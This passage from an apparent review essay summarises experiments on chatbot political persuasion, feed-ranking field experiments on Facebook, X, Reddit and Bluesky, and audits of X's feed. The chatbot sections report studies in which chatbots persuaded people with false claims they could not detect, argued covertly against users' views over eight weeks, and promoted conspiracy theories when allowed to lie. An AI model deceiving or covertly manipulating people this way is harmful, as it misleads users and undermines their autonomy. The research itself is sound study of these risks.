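| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their old conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said instead, but it produced no statistically significant improvement. Some rules favoured the AI. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied.

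In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found sizeable effects on political behaviour but raised doubts about how much attitudes reveal. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that what changes people's minds can be unrelated to what gets them to act.

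The effects faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An effect of 1.9 points is still remarkable so long after one conversation, but it is a poor guide to how someone will vote if a campaign contacts them once in the spring.

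### Facts, true and false

The AI was more persuasive than the debaters mostly because it said more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. Persuaders who relied on stories or shared values did no better than those who relied on information.

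That comparison can't fully separate the effect of the number of claims from the effects of length and speed. *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested chatbots arguing against conspiracy theories, made one change at a time. Only telling the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments clearly made it less persuasive. Telling it to be brief halved the length of its answers and cut the number of claims by about a third, without detectably reducing its persuasiveness. The two findings may be compatible, because the curve Hackenburg and colleagues fitted implies that each extra claim adds less than the one before, so cutting 26 claims to 18 should matter much less than cutting 37 to 12.

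*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the December studies, explains that larger models are also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. But extra training can matter as much. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that training specifically for persuasion made some models up to 51% more convincing. A campaign may therefore not need the newest model.

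*The Levers of Political Persuasion* checked nearly half a million claims and found that the more information the chatbots gave, the less accurate it tended to be. A chatbot pushed to produce more facts may run out of accurate ones. In the election experiments, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims than those that argued for left-wing ones.

Participants in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues seemed unable to tell when their conversation partner made false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people felt they had learned as much from them. Susser and colleagues count lying as manipulation, so by their definition a chatbot that persuades someone with invented statistics has manipulated her,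 even if she knew it was trying to persuade her.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the truth has an advantage in persuasion. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. The researchers allowed the chatbots to lie. Chatbots on both sides changed people's beliefs substantially, and those arguing against the theory were not consistently more persuasive. People trusted AI more after a chatbot had promoted the theory to them.

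However, a later correction reversed the harm. Telling the model to provide only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 nearly always refused to promote them. A developer that wants persuasion to depend on the facts can therefore do a good deal to achieve this. But accurate claims can still mislead by omission, like the prosecutor's evidence in Chandra and colleagues' comparison.

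Warnings have had mixed results. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the chatbot would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of an economic misconception if they saw it as politically biased, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection from a brief lesson. People may not mind a chatbot trying to persuade them as long as they think it is politically neutral. Warnings of bias still failed with the writing assistants, perhaps because people guard against someone else's argument more readily than against a sentence they are about to adopt as their own.

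### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A common fear about chatbots is that they will shift people's views slowly, during conversations about other things, without anyone noticing. The experiments described so far can't test this, because they are short and put the political topic in front of people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested it with 3,160 people over eight weeks. They randomly gave each person one of the following:

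- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. If it were 20 points on a 100-point scale, the covert chatbot would have moved people by 0.7 points and the open conversation by about 7. On a question with two possible answers, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

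This is the best evidence so far on slow, hidden influence, and it is reassuring. The covert chatbot's method and goal were both secret, so it met nearly all the requirements in the standard definitions of manipulation, but it had very little effect. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

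The contrast may be overstated because the open conversation came at the end, so people had less time to forget it. If its effect faded as much as the AI's did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would shrink from 21 points to about 3 within a year. The hidden effect might shrink too, but the gap would still be much narrower than it first appears.

The result could mean that people resisted the covert arguments, but it could also mean that economic policy rarely came up while they were asking for recipes and help with emails. In that case, a topic that people discuss often could give a different result. People didn't notice the writing assistants' influence either, yet their views moved by nearly half a point in one sitting, which suggests that hidden influence isn't always weak. The difference may be that a writing assistant can make a slanted suggestion every time someone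 pauses over a political sentence, while a chatbot in general use can only make its arguments when a relevant topic comes up.

The covert chatbot also argued against what people already believed. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with them, and people seem to prefer it, so they might raise political subjects with it more often. The eight-week experiment therefore provides little evidence about how chatbots reinforce beliefs. An equally long experiment with a sycophantic chatbot would be more relevant.

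A shift of one percentage point could decide a close election if one company's chatbot moved everyone's views in the same direction. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against each person's view, so its effects on a real population would largely have cancelled out. A company with a political aim would have its chatbot favor one side, and this would be hard to detect, because it took an experiment with thousands of people to detect an effect this small.

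### From paid attention to ordinary use

Most chatbots have no instructions to argue for anything. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue a side with models that only gave information. The models told to argue persuaded people, but the others had no detectable effect, and the experiment was large enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Other researchers have reported that ordinary conversations can shift political views, so the question isn't settled, but the large effects in the persuasion studies clearly depend on somebody telling the model to argue a side.

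A campaign's chatbot can persuade only the people who talk to it. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had volunteered, earned about £12 an hour, and had to pass a check that they were taking part properly. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish between people receiving a message and accepting it, both of which persuasion requires. Suppose a chatbot changes the minds of 10 in every 100 people who talk to it, but only 1% of voters do so. It wins over 1 voter in 1,000. An advertisement that persuades only 1 viewer in 100 but reaches half the electorate wins over 5 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how a chatbot that is more persuasive than advertisements in an experiment can still win over fewer voters in a campaign.

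Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that no comparable effect has appeared outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

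The gap could narrow if people started seeking out political conversations with chatbots, as many already do when they bring Grok into arguments on X. No experiment has yet tested the effect of many open conversations over months. Velez and colleagues gave each person only one, and Hackenburg and colleagues say repetition might sustain or compound the effects.

If rival campaigns had equally good chatbots, their efforts might partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models would then gain influence, because they decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. Another possible benefit they see is that small charities and local campaigners could afford skilled advocacy for the first time.

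The persuasion in these experiments is one-way. Whoever writes the model's instructions chooses which way it pushes opinion, and the conversations don't change the model. It can adapt to a person within a conversation, but that doesn't affect what it tells the next person. Persuasion becomes part of a feedback loop only if the people who are persuaded go on to influence others or supply the text and ratings used to train a later model.

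Costello and colleagues measured one step in that direction by asking participants to write mock social media posts after their conversations. Chatbots that argued against a conspiracy theory had a large positive effect on the posts, while those that argued for one changed what people believed but had little effect on what they posted.

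## Field experiments that changed people's feeds

Many more voters scroll through ranked feeds than will ever have a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot. Researchers can run randomised experiments on feeds too, in a more natural setting, because participants keep using their own accounts for weeks or months.

Most of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other party. Participants usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A Democrat who gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 35 has a gap of 40 points, about the average in a large American experiment in 2024.

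### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed the feeds of users who had agreed to take part in research with outside academics. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved some of them from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These people spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though Guess and colleagues found less uncivil language in their Facebook feeds. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Cutting down on reshared posts, in a related experiment, didn't change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

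Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber idea more directly, with 23,377 Facebook users. Meta's software estimated each user's politics and scored pages and groups by the politics of their audiences. For three months, Facebook showed one group of participants less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their leaning. The researchers reduced this content as much as they could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty. Like-minded sources supplied 36% of what this group saw, compared with 54% in the comparison group.

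This change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. That is roughly 4 points on the thermometer gap, if answers were about as spread out as in the 2024 experiment, so an effect of 1 or 2 points is still possible.

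The feeds also changed less than the headline figure suggests. Most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning, and posts from the other side increased only slightly. Participants also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. Only about 7% of what the typical American user saw on Facebook was about politics, so many of the demoted posts were probably nonpolitical posts from like-minded sources. Nyhan and colleagues demoted these on purpose, because a post can signal which side someone is on without mentioning politics. Still, it isn't very surprising that people's views of Joe Biden and Donald Trump didn't change when they saw fewer such posts.

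Although this research depended on Meta, the company could not block any results. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan and the text, received no payment for the work, and published their plan before they had the data. But Meta controlled the platform, and this led to a dispute about the chronological-feed experiment.

After the election, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed that these emergency measures reduced misinformation in users' feeds, and objected that Guess and colleagues had not taken them into account. Suppose the ranked feed normally contains 6 misleading posts in every 100 and a chronological feed contains 5. If the emergency measures cut the first figure to 3, the chronological feed would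 look worse in an experiment run at that time, although it is normally slightly better.

Despite this objection, random assignment still gives a fair comparison between the two feeds as they were in late 2020. The objection does weaken any claim about Facebook's ranking in general, especially the finding that a chronological feed exposes people to more untrustworthy sources. It matters less for the null result on attitudes, though people might have reacted differently if the alternative had been Facebook's usual ranking. The same problem can affect any study of a commercial feed, since companies may change their ranking without telling outsiders.

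### Switching X's algorithm on and off

If Ana's ranked feed led her to follow several accounts about break-ins, a chronological feed will keep showing her their posts. Removing the ranking may therefore have no effect on her views, even if the ranking originally changed them. To test for this, researchers also need people who have not been using the ranked feed.

X had such people, because it let users choose between a ranked "For You" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users a few dollars to stay on one randomly chosen tab for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They did this without X's cooperation. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had been using the ranked feed beforehand and 24% the chronological one, so the study amounts to two experiments. The table gives the effects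 in standard deviations. Positive numbers on the political questions mean a more conservative answer.

| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people compared | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Priority given to conservative issues | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
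| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

About 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They did not become more Republican or more hostile to the other party. Most of the change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely changed. However, the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

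To find out why only one of the switches had an effect, Gauthier and colleagues asked some participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. The ranked feed contained somewhat more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17% of posts instead of 15%), more posts by political activists, and less than half as many from news organisations. The researchers also collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. By the end, people who had switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who had switched away from it still followed much the same accounts as before.

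Following an account also changes what a person sees in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues worked out what each person's chronological feed would have contained at the end of the study. For people who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed, it would have had 60% more posts by conservative accounts than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. This is a feedback loop, because the ranking changed whom people followed, and that changed what they would see later even with the ranking turned off.

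The result about opinions is less secure than it looks from the total number of participants, because it compares 580 people who switched to the ranked feed with 626 who didn't. The combined effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations, which ranges from small to fairly large. The evidence about followed accounts comes from only 556 of these people. The finding that switching the ranked feed off had no detectable effect is more secure, because that comparison had three times as many people and would very probably have detected a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in the opposite direction.

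The two groups had also chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were on average slightly older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry. But people who turn off the ranking may want more control, or have some other trait that affects how they react to a feed, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude this. They also didn't switch anyone to the ranked feed and then back again. A group that spent seven weeks on the ranked feed and then seven on the chronological one would show directly whether the new opinions last as long as the new follows.

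Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry helps to explain the null results on Facebook. It fits the chronological-feed experiment well, since those participants had already seen years of algorithmic suggestions and kept the accounts they followed. It fits the experiment on like-minded sources less well, because that experiment pushed down posts from friends and pages that people already followed and still produced a null result.

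The difference in how much political content people saw may matter as much. Nearly half of the posts in the X participants' feeds were political, compared with around 7% on Facebook. The studies classified posts differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A feed with few political posts is unlikely to change many political opinions. For the same reason, the X result is weak evidence about TikTok or Instagram. It may not even apply to X today, because the owner can change which posts rank highest.

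### Fewer hostile posts, or more of them

Switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes many things at once, and the changes can differ by platform. The chronological feed was more political than the ranked one on Facebook and Instagram, but slightly less political on X. Other researchers have therefore kept the ranked feed and changed only one kind of post.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder X feeds before participants saw them. A language model checked every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth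 of participants' feeds.

The study ran for ten days with 1,256 people in the summer before the 2024 US election. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. In one experiment, it then moved hostile posts so far down the feed that participants saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own comparison group.

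People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. The first effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 points. But the two experiments moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions, which would be unlikely if the posts had no effect. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, which means few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

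Piccardi and colleagues also placed short questions in the feed. People shown fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, and people shown more reported increases of about the same size. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey, a day after the experiment ended. The change in warmth was still there, but nobody measured it again.

The researchers found no statistically significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted, but this gives a company only weak reassurance that demoting hostile posts would not reduce engagement. The repost rate was 1.07% with added hostile posts and 0.52% without them. In the other experiment, it was 0.46% with hostile posts demoted and 0.74% without the demotion. Both differences are in the direction a critic of engagement ranking would predict, but the study was too small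 to tell whether they were due to chance.

### Five rankings on three platforms

In the largest test of replacement rankings, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) held a competition inviting researchers to propose rankings that might improve relations between political opponents. They built three of the entries, added two rankings of their own, and tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They had to contact over 250,000 people and spend more than $400,000 to get a final sample of 9,386.

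Two of the rankings used software from Google's Jigsaw unit that detects qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One promoted posts with these qualities, and the other also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third ranking replaced some political posts with ones that broke political stereotypes, such as a conservative praising a Democrat. A fourth, called "diverse approval", replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. This made it the closest of the five to bridging, which means promoting content that wins approval from people who usually disagree. The fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

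In the table, an asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level. Polarization and user experience are measured in standard deviations, and time is measured in minutes per day.

| Ranking | Affective polarization | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Promote constructive posts, demote toxic ones | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
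| Challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 points from an average of 40, leaving more than 96% of it in place. Stray and colleagues compare this reduction with the long-run rise in American polarization of 0.6 points a year, which makes it equal to about two and a half years' increase.

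Even this small effect calls for caution. The effect on the combined index, which also includes how comfortable people are with having friends in each party, was statistically significant, but the effect on the thermometer gap alone was not. All five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that many different designs might work. But they compared every ranking with the same control group, so if that group became slightly more polarized by chance, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarization.

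The result is within the limits set by the Facebook research. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the best rankings here achieved about a third of that, so the two sets of results may be consistent about how much a feed can change attitudes in a few months. Comparison with Piccardi and colleagues is harder. Their 2.1 points measure only warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 points here measure the gap in warmth between the parties, which shrank partly because people cooled towards their own side.

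The diverse approval ranking's weak results aren't good evidence against bridging. The ranking relied on a language model's guesses about what an average Republican and an average Democrat would like, and the researchers did not systematically check those guesses. The experiment also could not reliably distinguish the rankings from one another, as the team explains in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. The table supports only the conclusion that demoting toxic posts and adding news are the most promising candidates.

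The rankings made people's reported experience slightly worse on average. The survey asked whether they had recently learned something useful, had a meaningful connection with someone, or seen something bad for the world. The decline was clearest for the two rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Both inserted posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow, and news in an election season may have been depressing. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. Trust in other people rose slightly.

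The paper's headline figures show that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rose by 0.32 on X. It presents these as averages for all five rankings, but they match its figures for the two constructive-post rankings alone. A simple average of the five gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X. The results for individual rankings are a better guide. Most of the rankings reduced time on Facebook and increased it on X, for reasons that remain unknown.

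Stray and colleagues conclude that a less polarizing feed need not conflict with a platform's business. That may be true for X, where demoting toxic posts increased the time people spent on the site by about 16%. This suggests that X's own ranking was not very good at keeping these users there. On Facebook, the same ranking reduced time spent by nearly 7%. Meta is unlikely to regard that loss as minor, given that Pinterest's engineers thought a 0.1% rise in weekly users was worth reporting.

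Participants also had little exposure to the changed feeds. They spent an average of eight or nine minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, and the extension could not change the feeds in their phone apps, where most people do most of their scrolling. A review that Stray and colleagues cite found that other ways of reducing polarization, mostly single sessions, moved thermometer ratings by an average of 5.4 points. Those effects tend to fade, while a platform could leave a new ranking in place indefinitely.

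### What people think their neighbours think

Changing a feed may alter what someone believes about other people before it alters her own opinions. William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Their experiment covered the eight weeks around the 2024 election. They randomly gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds, as Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes:

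- a feed that predicted engagement, in the style of X or Facebook
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the reach of the most prolific posters and of toxic posts, and favoured constructive ones

The researchers wrote the ranking algorithms themselves, so they knew exactly what each one did and that nobody would change it during the experiment. But their engagement feed only imitated the commercial ones, and they tested it on a platform whose users lean left.

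The engagement feed showed people more political posts and more moral outrage than the chronological feed did, and the difference grew after the election. It then showed them 57% more political posts, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), and nearly 80% more outrage. They also came to believe that people in their network disliked the other party more, a change of about 4.5 points after the election, according to a summary of the paper *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

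One result surprised the researchers. They had expected people who saw more toxic posts to think that others found such posts acceptable. Instead, these users thought their network was less tolerant of toxicity than it really was. Brady's explanation is that toxic posts usually attract angry replies, so the feed shows the disapproval along with the offence. (The university's press release has him describing the error the other way round, but the other two accounts agree with each other, and only their version would have been a surprise.)

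Participants' own opinions on issues did not become detectably more extreme, and they did not post, like or share differently. The diversified feed reduced toxic and outraged content and gave people a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable, but it didn't significantly change how hostile they thought the parties were to each other. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. In the three-platform experiment, by contrast, people reported a slightly worse experience, perhaps because two of its rankings inserted posts they hadn't asked for, while the diversified feed mainly made the loudest accounts less prominent.

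A resident who wrongly thinks that her neighbours despise the other side may see no point in going to a public meeting about the parking charge, even if her own view of the charge hasn't changed. A survey of only her own attitudes would show no effect. But eight weeks is a short time, and Brady and colleagues didn't test whether misjudging others changes what people do in public life.

### One changed feed in an unchanged network

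Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States during the 2020 experiments, or about 10,000 for every participant in the study of like-minded sources. A participant's feed changed, but their friends, the politicians they followed and the journalists they read still had the old one. Such an experiment measures the effect of changing one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same. A company or a legislator usually wants to know the effect of changing everyone's feed, which could be quite different.

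The model of AI editing by Tsirtsis and colleagues shows how large the difference could be. When the whole town used the editing tool, residents' average opinion of the parking charge rose from 0.45 to about 0.53. If researchers instead used the tool only on the posts that one typical resident reads, her opinion would rise to 0.485 and stay there, because the opinions of the people who write those posts wouldn't have changed. Even with sound randomisation and a large enough sample, the experiment would measure an effect of 0.035, less than half the effect of about 0.08 from adopting the tool everywhere.

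Several things that could respond to a platform-wide change stay fixed in this kind of experiment. A participant who becomes calmer may share calmer posts, but her friends are rarely in the study, so the effect doesn't return to her through their posts. People who write posts have no reason to adapt when the ranking changes for only a few thousand readers. The platform's prediction model learns from all users, so the participants barely affect it. And a browser extension mostly reorders posts the platform has already selected.

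For these reasons, and because they couldn't alter the apps on people's phones, Stray and colleagues expect that a platform adopting their rankings would reduce polarization by more than they measured, though their design can't estimate these wider effects. The direction of these effects is also uncertain. If posts gained reach by sounding compassionate and curious, some people would learn to put hostile messages into compassionate language, and those messages would reach more readers. A ranking that worked on posts written for the old system might then do less once people were writing for the new one. The effect on X could also go either way. If everyone moved to the ranked feed, conservative activists would gain followers and might post more, but their opponents might post more too.

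Averages across participants can hide a ranking's effect on a small group of users. In the Bluesky experiment, only 13.6% of people engaged with a toxic post, and the top 5% of participants accounted for three-quarters of all such engagement. That top 5% was about 100 people, or some 33 on each feed, which is far too few to show reliably whether a ranking changed their behaviour. Yet engagement feeds rank posts based on users' reactions, so those few people have a disproportionate influence on what everyone else sees. A ranking that made them less active could change the platform a great deal, even if it had no effect on the other 95% of users and the average hardly changed.

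Researchers can get closer to measuring system-wide effects by randomising groups instead of individuals. They could give one ranking to everyone in 20 towns and another to everyone in 20 more, so that most of a resident's friends and local politicians would have the same ranking as she does. The estimates would be less precise, because neighbours influence each other and live through the same local events. Forty towns of 1,000 people therefore provide much less information than 40,000 unconnected people would, and an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would be very hard to detect. People also have connections outside their town, and only the platform itself could run such an experiment on its main feed.

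Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose rankings like the ones in the experiment. If whole communities used these rankings, researchers could see how posters and readers respond to each other over a longer period, on phones as well as computers. But people who choose a calmer feed probably differ from those who don't, just as X users who had chosen the chronological tab differed from the rest. The researchers would therefore still need to pick at random which communities to invite first.

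## Audits of what deployed feeds promote

Audits measure what a feed contains, whereas field experiments measure how people respond when their feeds change. Auditors usually work without the company's help. They compare the posts a ranking system shows with another set of posts, and say the ranking promotes, or amplifies, whatever it shows more of. An audit can cover hundreds of thousands of posts, but it doesn't measure what anyone comes to believe.

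### How researchers audit a feed

| Method | What researchers do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Donated feeds | Volunteers install a browser extension that copies the posts they see | People who won't install it, and usually what people see in phone apps |
| Automated test accounts | Software poses as a user with set interests and records the recommendations | Real people's choices, friends and browsing history |
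| Published source code | Outsiders read the code, or rebuild it and run it on old posts | The company's trained model and live data |
| Comparison with a chronological feed | Researchers check how the ranked posts differ from the newest posts by followed accounts | The ranking's earlier influence on whom people follow and what people write |

Google tracks people's visits to news sites, and YouTube's recommendations may depend on those visits, so a test account with no browsing history may get different recommendations from a real user. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) therefore designed test accounts that read news articles before collecting recommendations. Earlier audits mainly varied what the accounts watched on YouTube.

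A chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because earlier ranking may have influenced which accounts a user follows. Suppose Ana's ranked feed shows her 12 posts about break-ins in a day and her chronological feed would show 10. An audit would attribute two posts to the ranking. But if six of the ten come from accounts she follows only because the ranking once recommended them, the ranking is responsible for eight. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking does change whom people follow.

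Audits also go out of date. In 2022, Huszár and colleagues reported that Twitter's ranked timeline amplified right-leaning political content, but the company has since changed owners and updated its prediction model.

### The values X promotes

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether X promotes posts that fit its users' values. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X let the researchers copy their "For You" feeds and the posts from accounts they followed. The study used a psychological theory that distinguishes 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values, and a language model labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers then estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of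 promotion.

People tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation between a person's values and those in posts from accounts they followed averaged 0.30, on a scale where 1 means the same order of priority, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The correlation between a person's values and those the ranking promoted averaged −0.15. So when X ranked posts from accounts people followed, it tended slightly to favour values they cared about less. It gave the biggest boost to posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society secure, and ranked posts about caring for other people lower.

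The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study by the same team found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The result for Democrats is therefore more reliable, while the result for Republicans is close to zero in both studies. Participants didn't notice the mismatch, and on average both groups thought the feed matched their values slightly.

The partisan gap could arise even if X treats Democrats the same as other users, because Epstein and colleagues appear to compare everyone's values with a single list of promoted values. In the example below, two invented users see the same feed. It promotes four values, ranked in the order the study found for the broader groups of values to which they belong.

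| Value | Order in which the feed promotes it | First user's priorities | Second user's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Independence | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Achievement | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Caring | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Correlation with the feed | | −0.4 | +0.4 |

If Republicans tend to rank tradition higher than Democrats do, a feed that ignored politics altogether could produce a gap like this.

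The study also covers only posts from followed accounts. X draws about half its candidate posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and other evidence suggests that these posts matter politically. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 election. Right-leaning accounts benefited most when X showed their posts to people who didn't follow them.

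### Replies as a possible cause

Epstein and colleagues suspect that the mismatch comes from replies. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but for replies the correlation was −0.07 for Democrats and +0.06 for Republicans. In the feedback loop they propose, a Democrat replies to a post she objects to, and the model would then predict that she will reply to similar posts. The formula that X published in 2023 gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so she would see more such posts and object to those too.

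The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, and only 6.8% were replies. That is about 65, so each party's figure rests on a few dozen at most. Epstein and colleagues say their data fit the explanation but that it still needs to be tested with an experiment and a larger sample. Epstein also told 404 Media that X may simply contain more right-wing posts (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

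Stanford HAI's own news story about the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overstates the finding. It says that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they like, but the study found the opposite for likes and reposts.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave the explanation some support in his response to the study. He said the model's reply predictions had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts written to provoke anger. He also said that X had recently given predicted replies a 15-fold boost when the post came from a friend, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If X compared users with and without this change, it may already have run the experiment that Epstein and colleagues want, but outsiders have only Bier's statement as evidence of the result.

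### Posts people say they don't want

A person who cares most about helping others may still want to read about crime or football on X, so a mismatch between her general values and her feed doesn't prove that the feed shows her things she doesn't want. Asking her about particular posts tests this more directly.

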